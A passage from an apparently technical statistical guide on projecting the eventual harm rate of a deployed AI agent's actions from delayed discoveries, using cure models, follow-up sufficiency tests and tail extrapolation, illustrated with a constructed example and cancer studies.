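This flexibility helps an operator with short follow-up only within the ages already observed. The bumps stop at a chosen age and the hazard soon fades to zero after it, so the model gives no forecast of much longer delays. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Delayed Feedback Modeling for the Entire Space Conversion Rate Prediction*, instead divided the delay into days, with one last slot for everything later. They argue that the last slot holds few enough purchases to treat as noise. In the constructed example, however, the last slot after 90 daily slots would hold 44 percent of the eventual harms.

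If nearly all purchases come within a month, an advertiser also always has plenty of clicks old enough to have known outcomes, and it can estimate the delays from those. A newly launched agent has no such old actions. The advertising comparisons also score predictions for individual ads, so they don't show which method best projects a total. Even on that measure, the results vary. Ktena and colleagues found that Chapelle's method did best when they used a simple linear model on public data, but did worse than their proposed methods when they used a larger neural network on Twitter's own data.

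### An alternative without two groups

In the *promotion-time* model, each action leaves behind a random number of hidden faults, usually zero. People discover each fault after its own delay, and the action counts as harmful once somebody discovers the earliest one. If the number of faults follows a Poisson distribution with mean θ, and each delay has distribution G(t), the chance that an action is still silent at age t is

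**exp(−θ G(t))**

This chance levels off at exp(−θ), so p is 1 − exp(−θ). The name comes from cancer research, where the faults are surviving tumour cells and the delay is the time until one grows into a detectable tumour. Mould and Boag tested two models of the same form, written as the cured share raised to a power that rises from 0 to 1.

The choice between the two models hardly matters when harms are rare. When p is 1 percent and each fault follows the constructed delay curve, the promotion-time model predicts 560 harms by day 90 and the mixture model predicts 559. The mixture model is easier to explain, and both have the same main weakness.

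### Why early data cannot separate p from λ

For a Weibull delay, F(t) is 1 − e^(−x), where x is (t/λ)^k. This can be written as a series, x − x²/2 + x³/6 and so on. At ages far below λ, x is small and the later terms are negligible, which leaves

**p F(t) ≈ p (t/λ)^k = (p/λ^k) × t^k**

The only unknowns on the right are the shape k and the combination p/λ^k, so we can estimate these two from early counts, but not p and λ separately.

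To double p without changing p/λ^k, the scale must grow by a factor of 2^(1/k). With k = 0.7, that factor is 2.69, so λ rises from 120 to 323 days. The two versions of the constructed example then compare as follows:

| Harms found by | p = 1%, λ = 120 days | p = 2%, λ = 323 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 161 | 168 |
| 30 days | 315 | 345 |
| 60 days | 460 | 530 |
| 90 days | 559 | 671 |
| 1 year | 887 | 1,327 |
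| Eventually | 1,000 | 2,000 |

At day 10 the counts differ by 7, about half the random variation in such a count. By day 90 they differ by 112, more than four times the random variation. That seems enough to settle the question if k is known to be 0.7, as this comparison assumes, but an analyst with real data doesn't know k. With p still at 2 percent, a k of 0.627 and a λ of 533 days give 159, 304, 449 and 559 harms by the four ages from 10 to 90 days, very close to the constructed counts.

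The two explanations have similar likelihoods. If all 559 harms are independent, the log-likelihood of the best curve with p = 2 percent is about 1.7 below the maximum, and a 95 percent interval normally includes everything within 1.9. By that criterion, the day-90 data are compatible with about 760 to 2,200 eventual harms. The large-sample approximation used earlier for the register gave 710 to 1,680. Comparing likelihoods is more reliable here because the uncertainty extends much further upwards than downwards.

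An even harder test is whether the data can rule out the ordinary survival model, in which every action eventually proves harmful. The number of independent harms this takes depends on how old the actions are:

| Age of every action | Harms found in the constructed example | Harms needed to rule out p = 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 161 | about 5,800 |
| 30 days | 315 | about 1,200 |
| 60 days | 460 | about 450 |
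| 90 days | 559 | about 250 |

(The last column gives the number of harms at which the ordinary model's log-likelihood would, on average, fall 1.9 below the maximum.) On day 10, the 95 percent interval for the eventual total would run from roughly 230 harms to all 100,000 actions. Most of that range is implausible on common-sense grounds, but the discovery dates alone don't rule it out.

Harmless actions are much harder to separate from undiscovered harms when the harms resemble software vulnerabilities. If delays are exponential with a mean of 218 weeks, x is only 0.06 after 90 days, and an analyst who fitted a Weibull distribution would need more than 50,000 discovered harms to rule out p = 100 percent.

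All these figures assume that the delays follow a Weibull distribution. Some assumption about the tail is necessary, however many harms have been observed. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2018) explain in *Non-parametric cure rate estimation under insufficient follow-up using extremes* that if follow-up ends before the longest delays do, the data alone cannot determine the cured share. The usual estimate, which takes p from the highest point of the observed curve, is then too low. In the constructed example it would be 0.559 percent at day 90, which counts no harms beyond those already found. Fitting a Weibull distribution gives an estimate of the harms still to be found, and fitting another family of distributions would give a different estimate.

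### Action types and other covariates

An operator may expect permission changes to cause harm more often than messages, and also to take longer to reveal it. Farewell's version of the model has a separate equation for each effect. If z is 1 for a permission change and 0 for a message, the equations are

**ln(p/(1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁z**

**ln λ = c₀ + c₁z**

A positive b₁ means that permission changes are more often harmful, and a positive c₁ means that people take longer to discover the harms these changes cause. Sy and Taylor call the two parts of the model *incidence* and *latency*. In their application to tonsil cancer, a tumour's stage and the radiation dose could affect whether the cancer came back, how soon, or both. Their method leaves the basic shape of the delay curve unspecified and assumes that covariates multiply the hazard by a constant.

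b₁ and c₁ are confounded in early data, just as p and λ are. Suppose permission changes produce twice as many discovered harms per action by day 10 as messages do. Permission changes could be twice as harmful, or, with k = 0.7, they could be equally harmful but have their harms discovered 2.7 times as fast. If the operator has good reason to think both types have the same delay curve, the ratio of their early harm rates at equal ages estimates the ratio of their eventual rates, even when neither eventual rate is known.

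The same applies to versions of an agent. Suppose that a new version of the constructed agent lowers p from 1 to 0.7 percent, while a better monitoring tool shortens λ from 120 to 40 days. Per 100,000 actions, the counts would be:

| Age | Old version | New version with better monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 161 | 221 |
| 90 days | 559 | 580 |
| 1 year | 887 | 694 |

The new version is safer, but it looks worse for more than three months. A model with a single hazard ratio can't describe curves that cross like this, but a mixture cure model can, because it lets a covariate speed up discovery while lowering the number of harms.

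Each covariate adds one or two parameters, and each action type needs enough discovered harms to estimate them. For rare types, it is often better to let p vary by type and assume a common k, or to borrow the delay curve from a type whose harms are discovered in the same way.

### When only a few harms are known

The precision of a mixture cure model depends far more on the number of discovered harms than on the number of actions. In Mould and Boag's groups of about 100 to 150 patients, the estimated cured share typically had a standard error of 5 percentage points, even with long follow-up and a third or more of the patients dying of the disease. Halving that error would take four times as many patients.

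If the constructed agent had executed only 5,000 actions, people would have discovered about 28 harms by day 90. Even an analyst who knew the delay curve exactly could only narrow p to between about 0.7 and 1.5 percent. If k and λ were unknown, the data would set no useful upper limit on p, and in roughly a quarter of such data sets the best estimate of p would be 100 percent.

Shared root causes reduce the effective number of delays further. If the 559 constructed harms came from the 40 root causes supposed earlier, they would count as at most about 40 independent delays, far fewer than the about 250 needed at day 90 to rule out p = 100 percent. The interval of 760 to 2,200 would then be much too narrow.

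The standard errors that software reports can be too small to reveal the problem. Sy and Taylor simulated data sets of 50 or 100 patients and fitted both a Weibull cure model and their own more flexible one. When many patients dropped out early, the standard errors for the incidence part were much too small in both models. When only a few patients had the event, the estimated effects on timing became unstable. An analyst can guard against this with a *profile likelihood*, which involves fixing p at a series of values, such as 0.6, 1, 2, 5 and 100 percent, refitting the delay curve for each, and comparing the log-likelihoods. If the log-likelihoods hardly change between 1 and 100 percent, the data don't really support the estimate of p, even if its reported standard error is small.

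Sy and Taylor stabilised their model by treating every patient still event-free after the last observed event as cured. They recommend this only if a cured group clearly exists and follow-up extends well beyond when most events occur. An operator who applied the rule at day 90 would count every silent action as harmless and get a p of 0.559 percent. Some software may apply such a rule by default, so an analyst should check whether theirs does before relying on a suspiciously precise result.

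Fixing one parameter, as Mould and Boag did, is safer if its value comes from a comparable earlier record. In the constructed example, if the analyst knew from a previous agent that k is 0.7, the interval at day 90 would shrink from 760–2,200 eventual harms to roughly 830–1,370. At day 10, knowing k alone would still leave no useful upper limit. If the analyst also knew λ, the 161 harms would give a total of between about 850 and 1,150. The previous agent's values are a good guide only if people discover the new agent's harms in the same way. A change in monitoring, the kind of work or the customers who report problems could put the true total well outside that range.

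## Testing whether follow-up has been long enough

An analyst with no comparable earlier record can avoid choosing a delay curve by waiting until people stop discovering harms. The share of actions found harmful by then is the eventual harm rate. But discoveries can pause and resume, so the analyst has to judge whether they have stopped for good.

Statisticians call follow-up *sufficient* if the longest observed age exceeds the longest possible discovery delay. When follow-up is sufficient, the discovery curve, which shows the share of actions found harmful by each age, ends in a flat stretch at height p. If follow-up is shorter, the curve ends at p × F(longest age), which is only a lower bound on p.

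Some harms have a maximum delay, such as invoice disputes that customers must file within 60 days. But Weibull and lognormal delays have no upper limit, so under the strict definition no finite follow-up is sufficient for them. Yuen and Musta (2024), in *Testing for sufficient follow-up in survival data with a cure fraction*, therefore call follow-up "practically" sufficient once nearly all of the eventual events, say 99 percent, have happened. The constructed example reaches that point at an age of 1,063 days, almost three years. The 99 percent has to refer to the harmful actions. If an operator required only that no more than 1 percent of *all* actions still have a harm to come, the constructed agent would pass on launch day, because no more than 1 percent of its actions ever cause harm.

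### The height of the curve at its end

When actions differ in age, analysts usually draw the discovery curve with the Kaplan–Meier method. At each discovery, they count the actions that were still under observation and silent just before the action's age at discovery. If there were 50,000, they multiply the share still silent by 1 − 1/50,000. One minus the final share is the Maller–Zhou estimate of p. Maller and Zhou proved in 1992 that this estimate approaches p as the data grow if and only if follow-up is sufficient. If every action were 90 days old, even a billion actions from the constructed agent would give an estimate of 0.559 percent instead of the true 1 percent.

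The end of the curve is often estimated from very few actions. Suppose that 500 of the constructed agent's 100,000 actions came from a pilot and are 300 days old, and the rest are 90 days old. One harm discovered in the pilot on day 300 would raise the estimate by 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points, as much as 200 harms would in the full set. On average the pilot would produce only about 1.5 discoveries between days 90 and 300, and there is a 23 percent chance that it would produce none, in which case the curve would be flat for seven months while 441 of the 1,000 harms remained undiscovered. Before trusting a flat stretch, an analyst should calculate how many discoveries to expect along it if harms were still being discovered.

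### The Maller–Zhou test

Maller and Zhou also proposed a test whose null hypothesis is that follow-up is *insufficient*. If discoveries would have continued past the end of follow-up, the latest one should lie very close to the end, so a long gap is evidence that they have stopped. The test has four steps:

1. Find the longest observed age, Y, and the longest recorded delay, L.
2. Take the gap, Y − L, and mark off a window of the same length that ends at the latest discovery. It runs from 2L − Y to L.
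3. Count the discoveries in the window, including the latest. Call this number N.
4. Calculate α = (1 − N/n)^n, where n is the number of all actions, harmful or not. If α is below 0.05, reject the null hypothesis and conclude that follow-up is sufficient.

For large n, α is close to e^(−N), so three discoveries in the window are enough to reject, which makes the test far too easy to pass. When every action in the constructed example is 90 days old, people discover about 2.8 harms a day, and the average gap is about a third of a day. The window then contains two discoveries on average, but by chance it contains three or more in 25 percent of such data sets. In those cases an analyst would wrongly declare the follow-up sufficient, and the intended error rate is only 5 percent. These figures assume that delays are recorded to the hour. With whole days, the gap is usually zero. According to Yuen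 and Musta, Maller and Zhou noticed that the error rate could be too high.

A later version of the test uses the same count with a stricter threshold. Mudunkotuwa, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *A Tutorial for Evaluating Cure Model Appropriateness*, apply it to 261 patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. The longest follow-up was 2,659 days, and the latest event (a death, a relapse or a failure to reach remission) came on day 1,679. The window is as long as the gap between these, 980 days, so it runs from day 699 to day 1,679. It contains 19 events, more than the critical value of 9.41, so Mudunkotuwa and colleagues conclude that follow-up was sufficient.

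One more relapse, on day 2,500, could have reversed that conclusion. The gap would have shrunk to 159 days, and the window would have contained only that relapse. The stricter threshold doesn't fully control errors either. In simulations from *Testing for sufficient follow-up in censored survival data by using extremes* (Xie, Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom, 2023), analysts using it would have mistaken insufficient follow-up for sufficient in 9 to 21 percent of data sets, again with a target error rate of 5 percent.

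An operator can also create a gap by accident. Suppose the constructed agent executed all its actions on one day, and the staff who confirm harms took the last five of the 90 days off. The latest discovery would be on day 85, and the window from day 80 to day 85 would contain about 15 discoveries. The follow-up would pass even the stricter test, although nearly half of the harms were still to come. The 30-day log described earlier has a worse effect because its latest traceable discovery is on day 30. By day 90 the window includes all 315 traceable harms, so the operator would pass the test easily.

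Changes in how closely people look for events also matter in medicine. Mudunkotuwa and colleagues examined a trial of 48 transplant patients, with active monitoring for one year and less systematic follow-up for up to 1.6 years. They found little evidence for a cured group in the full data, but both the plot and the calculations supported one when they cut the data off at one year. An operator who watches an agent closely after launch and later relies on complaints should repeat the analysis with the data cut off at the date of the change.

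### A test with the opposite null hypothesis

Xie and colleagues take as their null hypothesis that follow-up is *sufficient*. They test this by comparing the height of the curve at its end with an estimate that allows for later events. To make that estimate, they assume that the tail is light enough for the number of discoveries to shrink by a roughly constant ratio over successive equal periods.

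At day 90 in the constructed example, the test's recommended setting compares days 11 to 51 with days 51 to 90. People discover 247 harms in the first period and 137 in the second, a ratio of 0.56. If each later period of the same length had 0.56 times as many discoveries as the one before, people would find another 172 harms, for a total of about 730. The test statistic is the difference between this total and the 559 harms already found, divided by the total number of actions.

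To test whether that difference could be due to chance, the analyst resamples the original data with replacement several hundred times and recalculates the statistic each time. If the constructed harms are independent, the random error is about 54 harms, and the analyst would usually, and correctly, reject the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient. The difference of 172 is strong evidence that more harms will come, but it doesn't measure how many, and 730 is still a poor estimate of the eventual 1,000.

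The two tests agreed on both of Xie and colleagues' medical examples:

| | Acute monocytic leukaemia | Stage II breast cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 2,624 | 8,618 |
| Longest follow-up | 18.92 years | 18.92 years |
| Latest death from the cancer | 12.50 years | 18.25 years |
| Estimate of p from the end of the curve | 71.7% | 34.4% |
| Estimate allowing for later deaths | 71.7% | 42.3% |
| Null of sufficient follow-up | Not rejected (p-value 0.14) | Rejected (0.046) |
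| Null of insufficient follow-up | Rejected (0.0006) | Not rejected (0.42) |

An earlier study had concluded that stage II breast cancer needs 26.3 years of follow-up, which also fits these results.

If the test fails to reject the hypothesis that follow-up was sufficient, that doesn't prove the hypothesis, because there may be too little data to reveal the problem. In one of Xie and colleagues' simulations, 13.5 percent of the eventual events came after the longest possible follow-up. The test detected this in only 20 percent of data sets with 400 patients and 70 percent of those with 1,800. If the constructed agent had executed only 5,000 actions, the test statistic at day 90 would correspond to about 9 harms, with a random error of about 12. The analyst would rarely reject the hypothesis, although 44 percent of the harms were still hidden. The same could happen with all 559 harms if they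 came from 40 root causes, since the random error would grow from 54 to about 200.

Yuen and Musta recommend that anyone who is unsure use insufficient follow-up as the null hypothesis, because wrongly assuming that follow-up is sufficient does more damage than wrongly doubting it. Operators are unsure soon after launch, so the recommendation applies to them.

### How much longer to wait

An operator whose follow-up fails the test will want to know when to test again. *A parametric framework for assessing and estimating sufficient follow-up time in cure models* (2026) points out that the existing tests don't show this and proposes calculating the required follow-up time from a fitted delay curve.

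The required follow-up time is simple to calculate, but very uncertain with early data. On the true curve of the constructed example, 99 percent of the harms have surfaced after 2.9 years. The alternative curve with p = 2 percent, which fitted the counts up to day 90 almost as well, reaches 99 percent only after 16.7 years. An analyst can't use the required time to plan follow-up until the data have ruled out one of these curves.

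### Harms found per doubling of age

A quick check is to count the harms found in successive periods, each ending at twice the age at which it began, using only actions that have reached the longest age of interest. In the constructed example, people discover 129 harms between days 22.5 and 45, and 163 between days 45 and 90. The number found per doubling of age is still rising, so the curve doesn't show where the total will level off.

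In the constructed example, the gains from each doubling of follow-up don't begin to shrink until the longest age is about 233 days. Each doubling covers twice as much time as the one before, and until then the extra time more than makes up for the slower pace of discovery. Periods of equal length would make discovery seem to be ending much sooner, because people discover 395 harms in the first 45 days and 163 in the next 45.

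If harms are independent, the difference between 129 and 163 has a random error of about 17, so the rise of 34 is fairly clear. A proportionally similar rise among a few dozen harms would not be clear. The check can also miss growing gains in one kind of harm if it pools that kind with others. In the earlier constructed mixture of misdirected emails and wrongly opened folders, people discover 104 harms between days 7.5 and 15 and 57 between days 15 and 30, so the combined gains shrink even though the gains for folders grow from 18 to 34.

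The formal tests have the same weakness. *Testing for sufficient follow-up in cure models with categorical covariates* (Yuen, Musta and Van Keilegom, 2025) extends the test of practical sufficiency to data divided into categories. According to the paper, requiring every category to pass separately is safe but overly conservative, and often fails to detect follow-up that is long enough.

### Correcting for the missing tail

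If the gains have begun to shrink, an analyst can try to extrapolate them. Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom do this using extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Their main case is a *heavy tail*, in which very long delays are much more common than under an exponential distribution. Specifically, they assume that at long ages the share of harms still hidden follows a power law:

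**1 − F(t) ≈ C × t^(−1/γ)**

C is a constant, and a larger γ means a heavier tail. Doubling t multiplies the hidden share by r = 2^(−1/γ), whatever the age. Each gain is therefore r times the previous one, and the remaining gains form a geometric series. If the last two gains were g₁ and g₂, then r is estimated by g₂/g₁, and

**harms still to come = g₂ × (r + r² + r³ + …) = g₂² / (g₁ − g₂)**

In the constructed example at one year, the last two gains are 176 and 148, so r is 0.84. The formula gives about 784 harms still to come. Added to the 887 already found, they imply a ceiling near 1,670, when the true total is 1,000. The forecast goes wrong because the gains of a Weibull distribution shrink faster and faster:

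| Age | Harms found in the constructed example | Power-law forecast made at one year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months | 176 | (used for the forecast) |
| 6 to 12 months | 148 | (used for the forecast) |
| 1 to 2 years | 84 | 125 |
| 2 to 4 years | 26 | 105 |
| 4 to 8 years | 3 | 88 |
| Over 8 years | 0 | 466 |

More than half of the forecast harms fall after the eighth year, when the constructed agent has none. The forecast improves with longer follow-up, to 1,081 at two years and 1,008 at four, but the plain count is closer to the true total at all three dates. At day 90, when the gains are still rising, the formula gives an impossible total of −223 harms.

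Assuming a heavy tail leaves room for late harms, but it does not give a reliable upper limit. In the constructed mixture of emails and folders, the day-30 gains of 104 and 57 imply a total of about 640 harms, far below the true 1,000. Assuming a light tail does not guarantee a good answer either. In the running example, Xie and colleagues' extrapolation gives 945 at one year, which is much closer than 1,670 but too low.

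Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom use the data to choose a step smaller than a doubling, so the ages might be 234, 292 and 365 days. On the exact constructed curve, this lowers the one-year projection to 1,177. The improvement would be hard to obtain with real counts, because the two gains would be about 48 and 42, and their difference of 6 would have a random error of more than 9. The formula would therefore often give no sensible answer.

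### How well the corrections did in simulations

Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom tested their correction on simulated samples of 1,000 subjects, of whom 25, 50 or 75 percent would eventually have the event. The corrected estimate of p was always closer to the truth, on average, than the height of the curve. In most settings the correction worked well once follow-up reached about 60 percent of the age by which 95 percent of eventual events happen, though the worst case needed 80 percent.

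These results don't carry over to the running example, where one year is 63 percent of the corresponding age (575 days) and the correction still overshoots by two thirds. The simulated delays had either the kind of tail the method assumes or a known maximum that allowed an equivalent calculation, but the constructed Weibull distribution has neither.

Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom (2019), in *Nonparametric estimation of conditional cure models for heavy-tailed distributions and under insufficient follow-up*, let p and the tail vary with a covariate such as a patient's age. In simulations with 2,000 subjects, the correction again reduced the bias in p, but the estimate of γ was unstable and biased. The results were worst where about 60 percent of subjects would never have the event. In data on 929 colon cancer patients, the correction hardly changed the estimated share who would never relapse.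 It had a much larger effect on the estimated share who would never die, which suggests that follow-up was long enough for relapses but not for deaths. The method assumes the same maximum follow-up for every value of the covariate, so an operator can't use it directly to compare an agent's old version with one released last month.

The corrections described so far use only three or four points on the curve. Beirlant, Bladt and Van Keilegom (2025), in *Non-parametric cure models through extreme-value tail estimation*, instead use all of the longest observed times. They choose p and the tail together to bring the points as close as possible to a straight line on a plot suited to the assumed tail. Many combinations of p and tail fit almost equally well, so they also penalize values of p far from the height of the curve.

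Beirlant and colleagues simulated samples of 5,000 with p at 90 or 95 percent. When follow-up was insufficient, their estimates had smaller squared errors than the three-point corrections in all but one scenario, though their estimates tended to be too high in difficult cases. They also state that if follow-up stops at a fixed age, the estimate approaches p × F(that age) rather than p as the sample grows.

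A test on real data used records of 53,558 Norwegian mothers to estimate how many would have a second child. The curve ended at 70.7 percent, and two of the best-fitting estimates were 70.9 and 71.4 percent. The longest observed intervals between births were then hidden to imitate shorter follow-up. The estimate stayed stable until about 12 percent of the data was hidden, while the height of the curve was not stable over any range. This is encouraging for moderately short follow-up, but at day 90 the constructed agent's operator is still missing 44 percent of the eventual harms.

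### When harms are very rare

The smallest p in any of these simulations is 20 percent, in Yuen and Musta's study, while the constructed agent's p is 1 percent. Even at 20 percent, Yuen and Musta found insufficient follow-up harder to recognise and needed larger samples to control the error rate.

A low harm rate does not by itself prevent a precise estimate, because precision depends mainly on the number of independent harms. The constructed agent has 559 harms, whereas Escobar-Bach and Van Keilegom's simulated samples with p = 25 percent have 250 events or fewer. If the 559 harms came from only 40 root causes, the simulations would give little reason to expect a precise estimate.

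Some settings also stop working at low rates. Beirlant and colleagues' penalty depends on the squared difference between p and the height of the curve. If both are a hundred times smaller, the penalty is 10,000 times weaker and hardly restrains the estimate. An operator would have to rescale it, but the published simulations don't show how strong to make it.

The original Maller–Zhou test is misleading when only a handful of harms have been discovered. Suppose the constructed agent has executed 2,000 actions, and people discover harms on days 1, 3 and 5 and no others by day 10. The test's window runs from day 0 to day 5 and contains all three harms, so α is just under 0.05 and the analyst declares ten days of follow-up sufficient, even though about 17 of the 20 eventual harms are still undiscovered. The stricter version avoids this error because follow-up with fewer than ten discovered harms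 cannot pass it.

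## How the assumed tail changes the projected rate

While discoveries continue, the projected eventual harm rate depends on the assumed tail, because curves with very different tails can match the same early counts. The running constructed example comes from a Weibull distribution with 1,000 eventual harms, but a lognormal with μ = 6.08, σ = 2.69 and 2,000 eventual harms gives nearly the same counts up to day 90:

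| Harms found by | Weibull, 1,000 eventual harms | Lognormal, 2,000 eventual harms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 161 | 160 |
| 30 days | 315 | 319 |
| 60 days | 460 | 460 |
| 90 days | 559 | 557 |
| 6 months | 738 | 745 |
| 1 year | 887 | 947 |
| 3 years | 991 | 1,267 |
| 10 years | 1,000 | 1,570 |
| Eventually | 1,000 | 2,000 |

Up to day 90, the Weibull and lognormal curves differ by at most 4 harms, on day 30, when the random variation in the count is about 18. The pace of discovery on day 90 doesn't distinguish them either, because it is about 2.8 harms a day on both. After that, the pace drops much faster on the Weibull curve. Three years after the actions, people would be finding about 10 harms a year on the Weibull curve and 93 on the lognormal.

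### Rates by a horizon and the eventual rate

The two curves differ by 7 percent in the harms found within a year and by 100 percent in the eventual total. Two more constructed curves show the same pattern. One is the Weibull curve from the section on harmless actions, with 2,000 eventual harms (k = 0.627, λ = 533 days). The other is a lognormal curve with 5,000 eventual harms (μ = 8.73, σ = 3.48), which gives 162, 314, 457 and 560 harms by the four early ages.

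| Harms found by | Weibull, 2,000 eventual harms | Lognormal, 5,000 eventual harms | Highest of all four curves ÷ lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 559 | 560 | 1.01 |
| 6 months | 800 | 778 | 1.08 |
| 1 year | 1,091 | 1,040 | 1.23 |
| 3 years | 1,584 | 1,547 | 1.60 |
| 10 years | 1,929 | 2,199 | 2.20 |
| Eventually | 2,000 | 5,000 | 5.00 |

An operator who needs a number soon after launch should project the harm rate by a stated horizon rather than the eventual rate, and the horizon should preferably be no more than a few times the longest age in the data. In this example, the one-year rate ranges from 0.89 to 1.09 percent across the four curves, while the eventual rate ranges from 1 to 5 percent.

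Random variation also affects the one-year rate less than the eventual rate. The Weibull curves that produce the day-90 interval of 760 to 2,200 eventual harms give about 750 to 1,100 harms by one year.

Even one year is too far ahead to project reliably if follow-up is very short. After 10 days of follow-up, the 95 percent interval for the eventual total ran from about 230 harmful actions to all 100,000. The projected one-year counts at those two extremes are about 230 and 1,800, which differ by a factor of eight.

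A one-year rate also leaves out harms that people discover later, which matters most if those are the serious ones. For harms that stay hidden as long as software vulnerabilities do, even an accurately projected one-year rate would omit most of the total.

### Why a good fit does not settle the tail

Analysts often choose between distributions using *Akaike's information criterion* (AIC):

**AIC = −2 ln L + 2K**

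L is the model's maximum likelihood, and K is the number of parameters estimated. A lower AIC is better. The second term penalises extra parameters because they can improve the fit just by making the model more flexible. The Weibull and lognormal cure models both have three parameters (p and two for the delays), so their penalties are equal and the model with the higher likelihood has the lower AIC.

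The log-likelihoods of the first two curves differ by about 0.14 on the four early counts, an AIC difference of about 0.3. *Prediction of cancer survival for cohorts of patients most recently diagnosed*, which describes a way of averaging models, supports keeping every model whose AIC is within 2 of the lowest, because the evidence against such models is weak. By that standard, the early counts don't justify choosing between 1,000 and 2,000 eventual harms.

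Recording every delay to the nearest day would separate the curves better, but mainly by how many harms people find within the first day. Under the original Weibull curve, people find 34 harms within a day of execution, compared with 24 under the lognormal with 2,000 eventual harms and 30 under the lognormal with 5,000. With daily records, the 5,000-harm lognormal fits better than the 2,000-harm one by about 2 units of log-likelihood, mostly because its first-day count is closer to the Weibull's. An analyst who simply chose the better-fitting lognormal would add 3,000 harms to the projection, even though first-day discoveries are weak evidence of how many harms people will find after three years.

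In *Extrapolating Parametric Survival Models in Health Technology Assessment*, Gallacher, Kimani and Stallard (2020) used simulations to measure how often this goes wrong. Using the sample sizes and follow-up of four cancer trials, they generated 10,000 data sets from known distributions for each of 12 scenarios and fitted eight families of curves to each data set. They then compared the projected mean survival time with the true one.

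The scenario closest to an agent's log came from a breast cancer trial in which only 7 percent of 2,400 patients had an event before follow-up ended. When the true distribution was a Weibull, AIC selected the Weibull in only 7 percent of data sets. The models it selected came within 10 percent of the true mean in 23 percent of data sets, compared with 60 percent when the Weibull was always used. Always using the lognormal would have overestimated the mean by 36 percent on average. With complete follow-up, no distribution family's average error in the breast cancer scenarios exceeded 7 percent, so most of the error came from the missing tail.

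The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) doesn't provide an independent check on AIC. It penalises extra parameters more heavily, but both criteria measure fit over the same observed period. In one scenario, Gallacher and colleagues looked at the data sets where AIC and BIC chose the same model, and found that the projections were no more accurate than those from BIC alone.

A confidence interval doesn't include the uncertainty about the tail either, because software calculates it as if the chosen family were correct. The Weibull interval of 760 to 2,200 harms excludes 5,000, although a lognormal with that total fits the four counts about as well as one with 2,000. More data of the same age would not solve this. With ten times as many actions, the Weibull interval would narrow around 10,000 harms, but a lognormal with 50,000 would still fit the four counts acceptably.

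Health economists therefore sometimes reject the best-fitting curve. In *Cost-effectiveness of pazopanib versus sunitinib for metastatic renal cell carcinoma*, a comparison of two kidney cancer drugs, Amdahl, Diaz and colleagues (2017) fitted five families of curves to data from a trial of 1,100 patients. A three-parameter gamma distribution fitted best, but they considered its long tail implausible and used the Weibull, which fitted about as well as the lognormal and log-logistic. Rejecting a curve for its tail is defensible when doctors have watched many patients with the same disease for many years. The operator of a new kind of agent has much less basis for calling a tail implausible.

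### Projections for myeloma patients

Researchers can test a projection on medical records by hiding the later years of follow-up, projecting them from the earlier years and comparing the result with what happened. Bakker, Thielen and colleagues (2023) did this in *Extrapolating empirical long-term survival data* for 1,853 Dutch patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. For each of six patient groups, defined by treatment and data source, they built data sets that stopped 3, 6, 8, 10 or 13 years after the first patient could have joined, where the records ran that long. A 3-year data set contained only the patients who had joined by then, many of whom had short follow-up, much like the actions in a launch window.

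They fitted seven standard families, including the exponential, Weibull and lognormal, and more flexible *spline* models, which join curve segments smoothly. They chose among the models by AIC, BIC and eye, with two researchers judging every curve independently.

With three years of data, the projected mean survival of trial patients who received thalidomide ranged from 5 to 22.5 years over a 35-year horizon, depending on the model. The data included only 25 deaths, and 77 percent of the patients were censored.

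Bakker and colleagues measured the error as the difference between projected and observed mean survival over the first 8, 11 or 14 years, the longest follow-up available. In the trial data, the error fell most between the 3-year and 6-year data sets, and it was low for every treatment once at least 8 years of data were available. Projections from three years of data had large errors even in the bigger groups, so more patients did not make up for short follow-up.

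These averages make the models look more accurate than they are, because part of each projected mean comes from years already covered by the data used to fit the model. Bakker and colleagues therefore also calculated the error only for patients who survived to the point where the projection began. That error fell much less as follow-up grew, and it could still be considerable when only 30 to 40 percent of patients were censored. For an agent, the equivalent is the error in projecting the harms still to come, excluding those already found.

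No model was clearly best in the study. The standard families produced the largest errors, but often the smallest too. In the trial data, the model chosen by BIC usually had a smaller error than the one chosen by AIC or by eye. BIC usually selected the exponential model, whose overestimates and underestimates at different ages partly cancelled out. An operator could likewise get an accurate one-year total from a curve that is wrong about both early and late discoveries, so an accurate total would not be a reason to trust the curve at three years.

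Projecting deaths from myeloma is also easier in one respect than projecting agent harm, because every patient eventually dies. Bakker and colleagues could therefore use models without a cure fraction and project only the timing of deaths. An operator also has to project what share of the agent's actions will ever cause harm.

### Expert opinion in a leukaemia trial

When a treatment may cure some patients, the final height is unknown in medicine too. Tisagenlecleucel is a CAR-T therapy, which means that doctors genetically modify a patient's own immune cells to attack the cancer. Latimer and Adler report that when NICE, the body that decides which treatments England's health service funds, appraised it for leukaemia, the estimated share of cured patients varied by 35 percentage points between models. The committee rejected the manufacturer's preferred estimate because it was higher than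 the share of trial patients who had so far remained free of events. (The equivalent check for an agent is that p can't be lower than the harm rate already observed.)

In *Integrating expert opinion with clinical trial data to extrapolate long-term survival*, Cope, Ayers and colleagues (2019) projected five-year survival in ELIANA, a trial of the same treatment in children and young adults, using the 1.5 years of survival data published at the time. They fitted a Weibull, a Gompertz distribution (whose hazard can fall so fast that deaths practically stop) and several more flexible curves. They compared the fits using a criterion similar to AIC and considered a difference of 3 to 7 points meaningful. The Weibull scored 22.77, the Gompertz 22.84 and the flexible curves 24.54 to 24.78, all within 3 points of each other. The projected survival curves still differed substantially, and each had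 a very wide interval.

Cope and colleagues then interviewed seven specialists, six of them from the trial's own network of doctors. Each reviewed the same file of evidence and estimated survival at 2, 3, 4 and 5 years. For each time point, they gave the highest plausible value first, then the lowest, then the most likely. Cope and colleagues converted the answers into probabilities of death in each interval and added them to the trial data as if they were further observations. They fitted the model separately for each expert before combining the results, so adding experts would not automatically make the projection look more precise.

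In an anonymous online meeting, the experts unanimously preferred the Gompertz curve. Adding their estimates barely changed the curve's central projection but narrowed its interval. Some of that narrowing came from the experts' confidence, since nobody had followed the patients for longer.

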